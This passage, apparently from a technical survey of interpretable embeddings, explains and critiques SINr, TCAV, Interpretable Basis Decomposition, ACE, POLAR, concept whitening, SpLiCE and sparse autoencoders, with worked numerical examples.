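The community score is an earlier version of comprehensibility. The researchers averaged it over only the best-scoring coordinates needed to cover 90% of the links, so it may leave out the least readable ones. SPINE, a method that makes word vectors sparse, had higher community scores than DINE on three of these five networks but predicted links less well on all five.

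In *Explaining Node Embeddings*, Shafi and colleagues (2025) add a different penalty to existing embedding methods, the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) of the explanations. They prove that minimising this norm minimises a lower bound on the explanations' entropy. This does not guarantee that the entropy itself falls, but they report that the explanations improved and performance did not suffer.

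### SINr: coordinates built from communities

Another way to make coordinates match communities is to start with the communities. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) does this with a method called SINr. It first runs the Louvain algorithm, which divides the nodes into communities that have many links inside them and few between them. Each community then becomes a coordinate, and a node's value on it is the share of the node's links that lead to that community.

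In the network of six friends, A and B have the vector (1, 0). C has two friends in its own group and one in the other, so its vector is (2/3, 1/3). D has (1/3, 2/3), and E and F have (0, 1). Each number is exactly the share of a person's friends who are in one group, whereas the size of a DiSeNE coordinate only tends to reflect how close a node is to a subgraph.

The simple formula works well for link prediction. On Cora, a classifier that used SINr vectors was 84.5% accurate, against 70.8% with Deepwalk. On a network of 63,392 Facebook users, it was 91.5% accurate, against 85.9%, and computing the vectors took 6.7 seconds instead of 414. SINr did less well at assigning Cora's papers to known categories, where it reached 78.6% at best, while Walklets, which like Deepwalk is based on random walks, reached 85.2%.

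Prouteau and colleagues report that a linear model can recover a node's number of links from its SINr vector almost perfectly. This is puzzling because the formula divides by that number, so A would have the vector (1, 0) with either two friends or fifty, as long as they were all in the same community. The vectors in the experiment may therefore have contained more than the formula describes.

A variant, SINr-MF, also uses shared basis vectors: it approximates each node's row of the adjacency matrix by a weighted sum of the communities' membership vectors, which have a 1 for each member and a 0 for every other node. Prouteau and colleagues find the coefficients by gradient descent, which took about 6,500 seconds for the Facebook network. But if each node belongs to exactly one community, the best coefficient is just the fraction of the community's members that the node links to.

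The communities depend on a setting, γ, that controls how finely Louvain divides the network. In a network of emails within a research institution, γ = 1 gave eight communities, and a classifier predicted the nodes' known groups with 43.2% accuracy. With γ = 5, accuracy rose to 71.9%. Changing γ changes the communities and therefore what the coordinates mean, so a user has to justify the choice. Chance affects the communities less than γ does. In ten runs on each of two word co-occurrence networks, Louvain found nearly the same communities every time, with average agreements of 0.97 and 0.96 out of 1.

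### What the members of a subgraph have in common

SINr also shows a weakness in the measures. Its vectors for the six friends get a perfect comprehensibility score because Louvain's communities both define the coordinates and serve as the standard for judging them. But the score doesn't explain why A, B and C are friends. They could be colleagues, relatives or members of a choir. DiSeNE does not start from communities, so a high score on its coordinates is a real finding about the embedding, but it doesn't explain the friendships either.

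Prouteau and colleagues introduce their method with US airports grouped by state. If a third of an airport's connections lead to Texas, its Texas coordinate is a third, which anyone can understand because the group has a familiar name. A community found by Louvain has no such name and is only a list of nodes. They tested interpretability on words, using the word intrusion test, because readers could not spot an intruder in a list of anonymous Facebook users.

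The groups in a network may also differ from the categories that people use. When Prouteau and colleagues clustered Cora's papers by the similarity of their SINr vectors, the clusters scored only 0.36 for agreement with the known categories, where 1 means identical groupings. The best of the seven methods scored 0.44. The DINE study used communities found by Louvain instead of such labels, partly because earlier work had criticised treating labels as the true structure of a network. That is reasonable for measuring structure, but it removes information that could have been used to name the subgraphs.

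People also understand structures other than communities. In the journal version, Piaggesi and colleagues mention hubs and bridges in social networks, and protein complexes and regulatory circuits in biology. A coordinate that picks out the links around a hub might be easy for an expert to explain and still score poorly. This may partly explain the low scores on the protein network, though the researchers did not test it.

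None of the DiSeNE or DINE scores involves human readers. Lin, Neville and colleagues argue more broadly in *Rethinking Node Representation Interpretation through Relation Coherence* that the few existing methods for mapping node representations to understandable concepts lack validation, so their reliability is unclear. A direct test would show people some of a subgraph's members with their attributes, such as paper titles, and check whether they could identify other members.

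## TCAV and Interpretable Basis Decomposition: named concepts in image classifiers

Each coordinate of DiSeNE comes with a subgraph, but someone still has to work out what the subgraph's nodes have in common. In concept-wise interpretation, a person instead names a concept first, such as "striped", and then looks for the direction in the model's vector space that represents it. The direction can combine any number of coordinates, so the concept doesn't need its own channel, unlike in Network Dissection.

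### From example photographs to a direction

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To find the CAV for "striped" in one layer of an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the classifier as far as the chosen layer and record the vectors.
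3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. It computes v·a + b for a vector a and predicts "striped" if the result is positive.
4. Keep v. It is perpendicular to the boundary where v·a + b = 0, and it points to the striped side.

The image classifier doesn't change, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes. A few examples can be enough, and for some concepts Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

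A CAV reflects whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures used to train it, whether or not that is the intended concept. In one set of pictures of stripes, the three most similar to a CAV for "CEO" showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the photographs of CEOs.

### The TCAV score

A CAV shows that a layer contains information about stripes, but the rest of the model may ignore it. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) therefore measures how the score of a class, such as "zebra", responds to a small step along the CAV:

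S(x) = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a))/ε = ∇h(a)·v, as ε goes to 0

Here a is the layer's vector for photograph x, h(a) is the zebra score that the rest of the model computes from a, and ∇h(a) is the gradient, which lists the score's slope along each coordinate. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the zebra score is h(a) = a₁a₂ and the CAV is (0.8, −0.6). The gradient is (a₂, a₁), so S = 0.8a₂ − 0.6a₁. For four zebra photographs with vectors (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (1, 1), S is 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

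The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S. A concept that slightly raises the zebra score in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that strongly raises it in only three quarters of them gets 0.75. Kim and colleagues point out that one could also use the size of S.

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction, and tighten the threshold with a Bonferroni correction because they test more than one hypothesis. Others compare the scores directly with those of CAVs trained on random photographs alone.

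The test doesn't measure importance, because an average score close to 0.5 can still be statistically significant. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, an average of 0.52 over 500 independent runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also can't detect a bias in the concept photographs, because every run uses the same ones.

### Zebras, captions and retinas

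Kim and colleagues tested two classifiers trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. In one GoogLeNet layer, some CAVs for "dotted" had high scores for zebras, but they failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding them.

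These results are plausible, but nobody knows for certain what the classifiers rely on. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four models on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions always named the right class in one version of the data and were wrong at varying rates in the others. They then tested the models on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the models must have recognised cabs mainly from the image. For cucumbers, how much the models relied on the image varied with how reliable the captions were. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

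Fifty people judged the same question from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. They correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, captions and images are easy to separate, which is rarely true of other concepts.

The medical example was a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a relatively high score. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted wanted it to give this sign less weight. TCAV thus suggested a specific cause for a known error, but Kim and colleagues did not correct the model and check whether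 the error disappeared.

### Splitting a class into concepts

TCAV tests one concept at a time, so it can't determine how much of a prediction a whole set of concepts explains. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, addressed this with a method that produces a sum. It applies to the last step of a classifier, where the score of class k is

score = wₖ·a + bₖ

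Here a is the photograph's vector, wₖ is a fixed vector of weights for the class, and bₖ is a constant. The method decomposes the class's weight vector wₖ, and not the photograph's vector:

wₖ = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is the vector of a named concept, each s is a coefficient, and r is the residual. To obtain the concept vectors, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts from Broden, the labelled dataset used in Network Dissection. They then centred each classifier's weights and scaled them to length one.

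To build the sum, the method adds one concept at a time. It tries each remaining concept, refitting all the coefficients each time, and chooses the one that leaves the shortest residual. All coefficients must be positive.

Suppose the class "living room" has the weights w = (5, 4, 2), and there are three candidate concepts: "sofa" at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "wall" at (1, 0, 0) and "sky" at (−0.8, 0.6, 0). On its own, "sofa" fits best, with a coefficient of 6.2 and a residual of length 2.56. Adding either "wall" or "sky" would reduce that length to 2, but "sky" would need a coefficient of −1.6, so the method chooses "wall". After refitting, the result is

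(5, 4, 2) = 5×(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2×(1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2)

The coefficient of "sofa" has dropped from 6.2 to 5 because "wall" now accounts for part of what "sofa" covered before.

To explain one prediction, we multiply every term by the photograph's vector. If a = (2, 1, 3), the score without the constant is 20:

| Term | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 5 × (0.6×2 + 0.8×1) | 10 | 50% |
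| Wall | 2 × 2 | 4 | 20% |
| Residual | 2 × 3 | 6 | 30% |

The contributions vary between photographs, although the coefficients are fixed for each class. For a photograph of another living room, with the vector (3, 1, 0), "sofa" contributes 13, "wall" 6 and the residual 0. Since a is an average over positions in the image, each contribution can also be split by position, which gives a heatmap for every concept.

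In a real example, the largest contributions to the prediction "topiary garden" came from "hedge" (21.0%), "palm" (7.6%) and "tail" (6.6%). "Sheep" contributed 4.5%, perhaps because the hedges were clipped into animal shapes. The residual was 46.0%. For a ResNet50 trained on scenes, the residual averaged 65.9%, so the named concepts leave out most of what determines the score. Zhou and colleagues add that the residual might stay large even with a very large dictionary of concepts, because a model may use visual features that match no human concept.

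### What the human raters judged

Zhou and colleagues showed online workers two explanations of the same prediction and asked which was more reasonable. One explanation came from Interpretable Basis Decomposition. The other came from CAM or Grad-CAM, which each produce a single heatmap without named concepts, or from the channels that Network Dissection had named. Each comparison had 200 ratings from at least 40 workers. On average, the workers preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition for all four models tested.

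This result is hard to interpret, because an explanation that accurately describes a poor basis for a prediction will look unreasonable. For instance, when the classifier VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, one of the main contributions came from the concept "airplane". If the model really relied on features of aeroplanes, an explanation that omitted them would have seemed more reasonable but been less accurate.

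In a second experiment, the workers compared two models that had made the same prediction, both explained by the same method. When the explanations came from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the workers tended to rate ResNet50 as more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. They rated two versions of ResNet50, one of them mirrored, as mostly equal. This experiment is better evidence, since ResNet50 generalises better than the other three and the workers saw only one photograph at a time. However, Grad-CAM did about as well without naming any concepts.

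### Sensitivity and reconstruction

The two methods give different answers even when they use the same concept vectors. In the last layer, the gradient of the class score is w for every photograph. S is therefore always w·q, and a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. For the living-room example:

| Concept | Sensitivity, w·q | TCAV score | Coefficient in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 6.2 | 1 | 5 |
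| Wall | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sky | −1.6 | 0 | not used |

The sensitivity to "wall" is higher than its coefficient because the vectors for "wall" and "sofa" overlap. Sensitivities are similarities, so we can't reconstruct w from them, and TCAV has no residual to show how much the concepts miss. However, TCAV works in any layer. Interpretable Basis Decomposition can use Grad-CAM's gradients to handle models with several layers after the last convolution, but each photograph then needs its own decomposition.

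### ACE: finding concepts without a list

Both methods can only find concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) described ACE, which takes its concepts from the photographs themselves. ACE divides each of about 50 photographs of a class into segments of similar pixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to capture whole objects and the small ones textures. ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a normal input, computes its vector in a late layer, and groups the segments whose vectors lie close together. After removing outliers, it treats each group as examples of one concept and calculates that concept's TCAV score.

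Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. Thirty people tried to pick the one segment in six that didn't belong, and they succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. The clusters are coherent, but people agreed less on what to call them. On average, 56% of participants chose the most common word or a synonym.

The important concepts also affected predictions. With only the five most important concepts visible, the model reached about 80% of its original accuracy. With those five removed, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. People might not have thought to test for jerseys, but 48 of the 50 training photographs that the researchers inspected contained one.

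For 20 of the classes, the model recognised more than 80% of collages made by placing segments of the class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. The arrangement of the parts hardly matters for some classes, so a correct list of parts may be a nearly complete explanation for them. But ACE uses a neural network to measure how similar segments are, so it will miss distinctions that this network doesn't capture.

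### POLAR: word vectors between opposites

For words, opposites provide a ready supply of named directions. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, subtract the vector of one word from that of its opposite, such as "cold" from "hot", and use the difference as a basis vector. A word's new coordinates are the coefficients e₁, e₂, … that rebuild its old vector w from these differences:

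w = e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + … + eₙdₙ

In this space, the vector for "Alaska" should have a larger coefficient on cold–hot than on hard–soft. Unlike a TCAV score, these coefficients reconstruct the vector.

Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs of opposites for word vectors with 300 coordinates, so they needed a rule to choose among the possible descriptions. Their rule, the pseudo-inverse, gives the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. It tends to spread a word over many pairs, whereas a sparse rule would use few. (Methods that build sparse descriptions from dictionaries of words come later.)

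With close to 300 pairs, the coefficients became unreliable. A small example shows why. If the only two directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), nearly parallel like hot–cold and warm–cool might be, then

(1, 1) = −9×(1, 0) + 10×(1, 0.1)

The two large numbers nearly cancel, and neither is very informative about the word. When there are many more pairs than coordinates, the pseudo-inverse can avoid such combinations.

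Performance changed little in most tests. With vectors from Word2Vec, accuracy at telling atheist from Christian newsgroup posts rose from 81.2% to 84.9%, but accuracy on word analogies fell from 74.0% to 70.4%. To test interpretability, Mathew and colleagues gave three annotators ten pairs of opposites for each of 100 words. Five were the pairs to which POLAR gave the largest coefficients, and five were drawn at random from the lower half of its ranking. The pair that the annotators chose most often was among POLAR's top five in 87.6% of cases, against 50% by chance. The annotators' top five were the same as POLAR's in 8.6% of cases, against 0.5% by chance. The annotators agreed with one another on only two or three pairs per word, so a much better match was hardly possible. The test was also easy because the alternatives had small coefficients.

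### Concepts that occur together

All of these methods assume that a concept's vector represents that concept alone. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. When colours and shapes varied independently, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated. When only triangles could be red, they were more similar. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is irrelevant to that class. The model classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably did not use colour.

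A step along the "red" vector did raise the class score, so the calculation was right, but the name was wrong because the vector also contained some "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before trusting a score, rather than abandoning CAVs. Kim and colleagues had expected related concepts to overlap, and suggested training a CAV on one concept against others, such as stripes against dots and meshes, instead of against random pictures. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that a concept's score absorbs the contributions of correlated concepts, and proposes auditing several concepts together. Interpretable Basis Decomposition already fits its concepts jointly, but this can't remove the "triangle" from a "red" vector that already contains it.

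The overlap may be large in ordinary classifiers too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier to detect horses from the vectors of a ResNet50, and collected 50 pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses. The second classifier could detect horses even though none appeared in its training pictures. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained on mistakes in this way were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the normal classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

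High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a CAV is named correctly, although many researchers have used it as evidence. Some of the similarity may be legitimate, because an animal that looks like a horse shares real features with one. But the vector for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the vectors match their concepts better when they are trained to respond at the pixels people have labelled as the concept, or when they use the same weights at every position in the image. But even the ordinary CAVs carried some meaning. A step towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds in about 70% of cases, and that of most other classes in about 50%.

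Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that a CAV can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of pictures without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues studied a model that detects melanoma. When they compared pictures showing medical signs with random pictures, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. The vector represents the difference between the two groups of pictures, so anyone who reports a TCAV score should also report what the concept was compared with.

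### Different layers and positions

Nicolson and colleagues also found that a concept's TCAV score can change from one layer to the next. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, though linear classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both.

One reason is that layers are not linear. Suppose the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a coordinate changes the output by 1 if the coordinate was 2, but by nothing if it was −3, so adding a fixed vector in the next layer can't match this step for both inputs. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with each step along the earlier layer's CAV.

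They measured agreement with a score that is 1 if all layers give the same sign of influence, 0.5 if three layers agree and one differs, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The average was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but the score was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14%. They suggest that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept, and recommend testing several layers. This helps when the layers agree, but it doesn't justify choosing the layer with the most convenient answer when they disagree.

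Position causes a similar problem. Kim and colleagues join the channels' values at all positions into one long vector, so a CAV has separate weights for the left and right of the image. If the striped things in the examples are all on the left, the CAV will mean "striped, on the left". Nicolson and colleagues use this to test whether a model is sensitive to a concept's position. They trained a model to recognise striped triangles on the left, and its TCAV scores were high for "striped on the left" but often no different from chance for "striped on the right". If position is irrelevant, using the same weights at every position removes the problem.

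### Separating a concept and carrying it

A linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two groups, which is not always the direction in which they differ. The first is the decoding direction and the second is the encoding direction, and Doumanoglou and colleagues learned them as pairs. If stripes add (1, 0) to a photograph's vector, while brightness moves it back and forth along (1, 1), the classifier's direction is close to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the direction that stripes add.

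This can produce a wrong TCAV score. If the class score is a₂, stripes have no effect on it. But a step along (1, −1) lowers a₂, so the TCAV score would wrongly indicate that stripes count against the class.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose subtracting the average vector for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. In the example, brightness averages out and the result is (1, 0). They tested this on three datasets in which they could add or remove the concept, which let them measure its true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was, while the classifier's vector was better at detecting the concept.

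The better vector, the difference of averages, also helped correct a model. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to some melanoma pictures so that the model learned to use it as a shortcut, then retrained the model to ignore the timestamp's direction. In VGG16, the share of pixel importance on the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of averages, but only to 0.55 with a standard linear classifier. In ResNet18, that share hardly changed with either vector. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on pictures with a misleading timestamp but fell from 84% to 76% on clean ones.

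Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the two kinds of vector surprisingly similar in their ResNet50, so the advantage depends on the model and the data. The difference of averages also can't separate concepts that occur together. If most striped things in the examples stand on grass, the vector includes grass. Recent methods such as *ConEx* (2026) nevertheless use the difference of averages as the more robust choice.

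The objection matters less for Interpretable Basis Decomposition. A class's weight vector is itself a detector, so it makes sense to describe it as a sum of other detectors.

A CAV also varies with the random pictures used to train it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this on four kinds of data. Using more random pictures, which are easy to collect, therefore makes the vector stable. The TCAV score can still vary, because it depends only on the sign of S for each photograph. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive S and the other 40 have an S very close to zero. Tiny changes in the CAV can then move the score anywhere between 0.6 and 1. Averaging over several runs, as Kim and colleagues recommended, reduces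 this variation, but reporting the size of S would also show that the concept barely affects the classifier's output for those 40 photographs.

### Concept whitening: training the axes to match

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) object to fitting concept vectors to a finished model. Ordinary training doesn't make the model keep concepts apart, so there may be no good direction to find. Their method instead changes a layer so that each chosen concept lies along a coordinate.

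Chen and colleagues point out that all the vectors may lie far from the origin, which makes the directions from the origin to any two concepts nearly the same. They agree that this problem is easy to fix, and it hardly affects TCAV, because a CAV depends on differences between vectors. A more serious problem is that the vectors may be spread much more in one direction than in another.

Suppose the vectors have mean zero and two uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The examples of "airplane" average (10, 1) and those of "bed" average (10, −1). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the concepts are unrelated. Whitening subtracts the mean and rescales the space so that every direction has a standard deviation of 1. The averages become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

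Whitened vectors stay whitened under any rotation, and Chen and colleagues use this freedom to line up the concepts. They choose perpendicular axes q₁, …, qₖ that maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ·z over the examples of concept j)

where z is a whitened vector. In the example, the best axes are (1, 1)/√2 for "airplane" and (1, −1)/√2 for "bed". The rest of the model trains at the same time to classify images, so it can adapt to the new coordinates. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset.

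The whitening step replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each coordinate separately. Chen and colleagues report that models with this change were about as accurate as the originals after at most one more pass through the training data. If that holds for a given model, its axes can be made readable with little extra training and little loss of accuracy.

A coordinate named after a concept can still represent something simpler. In early layers, the pictures furthest along the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and those furthest along the "bed" axis had warm colours. Chen and colleagues regard this as useful for understanding how the model builds a concept from layer to layer, but someone who read only the axis labels would conclude that an early layer recognises aeroplanes. Perpendicular axes are also a poor fit for concepts that occur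 together, such as "airplane" and "sky". The same problem arose in the search for better axes by Doumanoglou and colleagues. Whitening doesn't guarantee that the averages of such concepts are at right angles.

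## SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders: large dictionaries for current vision models

Concept whitening gives each concept its own axis, perpendicular to the others, so it can't handle more concepts than the vector has coordinates. A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures probably distinguishes far more concepts than that. Recent methods therefore use dictionaries of thousands of basis vectors and describe each picture with only a few of them.

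### Three features in two coordinates

Suppose a model stores three features, "fur", "wheels" and "leaves", in a vector with only two coordinates. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), leaves = (−0.5, −0.87)

A photograph of a cat has the vector (1, 0). Its inner product is 1 with "fur" and −0.5 with each of the other two directions. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, only the 1 for "fur" remains. This also works for a bicycle or a tree. Storing more features than coordinates in this way is called superposition.

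The problem appears when features occur together. A furry toy on wheels has the vector fur + wheels = (0.5, 0.87), whose inner products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features seem to be present at half strength. If all three features are present in equal amounts, their vectors cancel to (0, 0). Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at a time.

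The two coordinates don't explain such a vector. The first coordinate is 1 for fur and −0.5 for both wheels and leaves, which makes it polysemantic. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because two axes can't have three separate meanings. A dictionary of all three directions can explain the vector, provided a rule chooses among the many descriptions the dictionary allows. In the toy example, the shortest description is "minus one unit of leaves", which is false. If we rule out negative coefficients, the description whose coefficients have the smallest sum is one unit of fur and one of wheels. These are the true amounts, which the inner products did not give.

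The directions interfere less in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the resulting "linear representation hypothesis" that every representation is a sum of a few vectors from a much larger dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions. They adopt it as a working assumption for the vision model DINOv2, although some of their results count against it.

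### SpLiCE: words as basis vectors

CLIP is trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared vector space. The vector for any word can therefore serve as a named basis vector, without the example photographs that a concept activation vector needs. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a large set of pictures from the web, leaving out near-duplicates. The vectors have 512 coordinates, so the dictionary has about 30 entries per coordinate.

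For a picture with the vector z, SpLiCE looks for coefficients w, none of them negative, that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ

The columns of C are the word vectors. The first term is the squared length of the residual, and the second penalises the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives a shorter description. Bhalla and colleagues chose values of λ that left 5 to 20 words per picture.

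SpLiCE doesn't allow negative coefficients because "minus tiger" means nothing to a reader. Even when a word has an opposite, CLIP doesn't place the two in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of opposites, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a similarity of −1. Allowing negative coefficients improved the fit slightly, but the chosen words matched people's captions less well.

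CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors lie in two separate cones, which makes it hard to write a picture as a sum of words. The average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two pictures or two captions, but close to zero between a picture and a caption. Suppose the word "dog" has the vector (3, 0, 1), "cat" has (3, 0, −1), and a photograph of a dog has (0, 3, 1). Both words have 0 in the second coordinate, so no sum of them can match the photograph's 3. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average word vector from the words and the average picture vector from the pictures. If these averages are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), the word "dog" and the photograph both become (0, 0, 1). SpLiCE then scales every vector to length one. To get back to a CLIP vector, it adds the picture average to the finished sum and rescales the result.

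SpLiCE's coefficients describe CLIP's associations as well as the contents of a picture. One test picture shows a knife stabbing an orange with a sad face. Bhalla and colleagues give its largest coefficients as 0.10 for "vitamin c", 0.08 for "oranges", 0.06 for "fresh orange", 0.04 each for "depression" and "unhappy", and 0.03 each for "food background" and "macro shot". These words cover the fruit, the mood and the close-up view, but not the knife. Vitamin C isn't visible in the picture, but captions often mention it alongside oranges. Similarly, "doll" was among the top seven concepts for ImageNet's pictures of kimonos, although all of them showed real people.

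### What the words leave out

CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "A photo of a dog". Bhalla and colleagues repeated this with vectors rebuilt from 20 to 35 words each:

| Dataset | Accuracy with CLIP's vectors | Accuracy with rebuilt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
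| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words per picture, the rebuilt vectors matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet (55.2%), but nobody would read an explanation that long.

However, the rebuilt vectors were not very similar to the originals. The dictionary of words often did no better on cosine similarity than a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the residual mostly holds information without semantic content, such as lighting or camera angle. The small loss of accuracy supports this, but the residual also contained meanings for which the dictionary had no word, because adding ImageNet's class names, such as "red-breasted merganser", raised accuracy significantly.

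CLIP is only approximately additive. When the researchers pasted two pictures into one image, the best approximation of its vector was about 0.48 times one picture's vector plus 0.45 times the other's. This is close to a plain average, but the sum was still about 40 degrees away from the actual vector (a cosine similarity of 0.76).

The coefficients are still useful for editing. When the researchers set the coefficients for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in pictures of faces, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This shows that the information about glasses is largely in the coefficients with those labels. However, the classifier used the rebuilt vectors, so the experiment doesn't test how the edit would affect CLIP itself.

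SpLiCE can also summarise a dataset. In the "woman" class of CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures, the ten most common concepts included "bra" and "swimwear". The researchers looked through the class's 600 pictures and found at least 70 of women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

A successor, PCBM-ReD, chooses its vocabulary to suit the model and the task. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, first use a sparse autoencoder (described below) to find recurring patterns in CLIP's picture vectors. A multimodal language model describes the pictures that show each pattern most strongly, and another language model shortens the descriptions to phrases and rates them. The method then picks phrases one at a time, choosing the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the picture vectors. Finally, it writes each picture vector as a sparse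 sum of these text vectors, discards the residual and trains a classifier on the sum.

With the residual discarded, the new classifier can use only the named concepts. It still averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a classifier trained on the original vectors. The gap was wider for skin tumours (81.39% against 83.18%), which Gong and colleagues attribute to general-purpose language models lacking the right medical terms. In tests on three of the datasets, accuracy had nearly levelled off at 300 concepts.

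### Sparse autoencoders: learn the dictionary, then name it

A sparse autoencoder needs no word list. It learns its dictionary from the model's vectors alone, so it also works for models such as DINOv2 that have no text encoder. For a vector v, it computes

a = σ(W(v − b)), v̂ = Da + b

The encoder W turns v into a list of numbers, a, often many times longer than v, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder D rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of its columns, the dictionary vectors, with the entries of a as weights. The constant b is a starting point shared by all inputs. People usually call each entry of a, together with its dictionary vector, a feature.

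In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

This is the same trade-off as in SpLiCE, except that training also adjusts the dictionary. A common alternative, TopK, keeps the K largest entries of a and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

SpLiCE solves a new minimisation problem for every picture, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients in one quick step. In the example of fur, wheels and leaves, no one-step encoder can get all the coefficients right, even with the perfect dictionary. The coefficient for "fur" should be 1 for the cat, for the toy on wheels and for a furry thing with leaves, so adding wheels or leaves must not change the encoder's value for "fur". But the directions for wheels and leaves span the whole plane, so that value would have to be the same for every vector, including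 those without fur.

### How single-minded the features are

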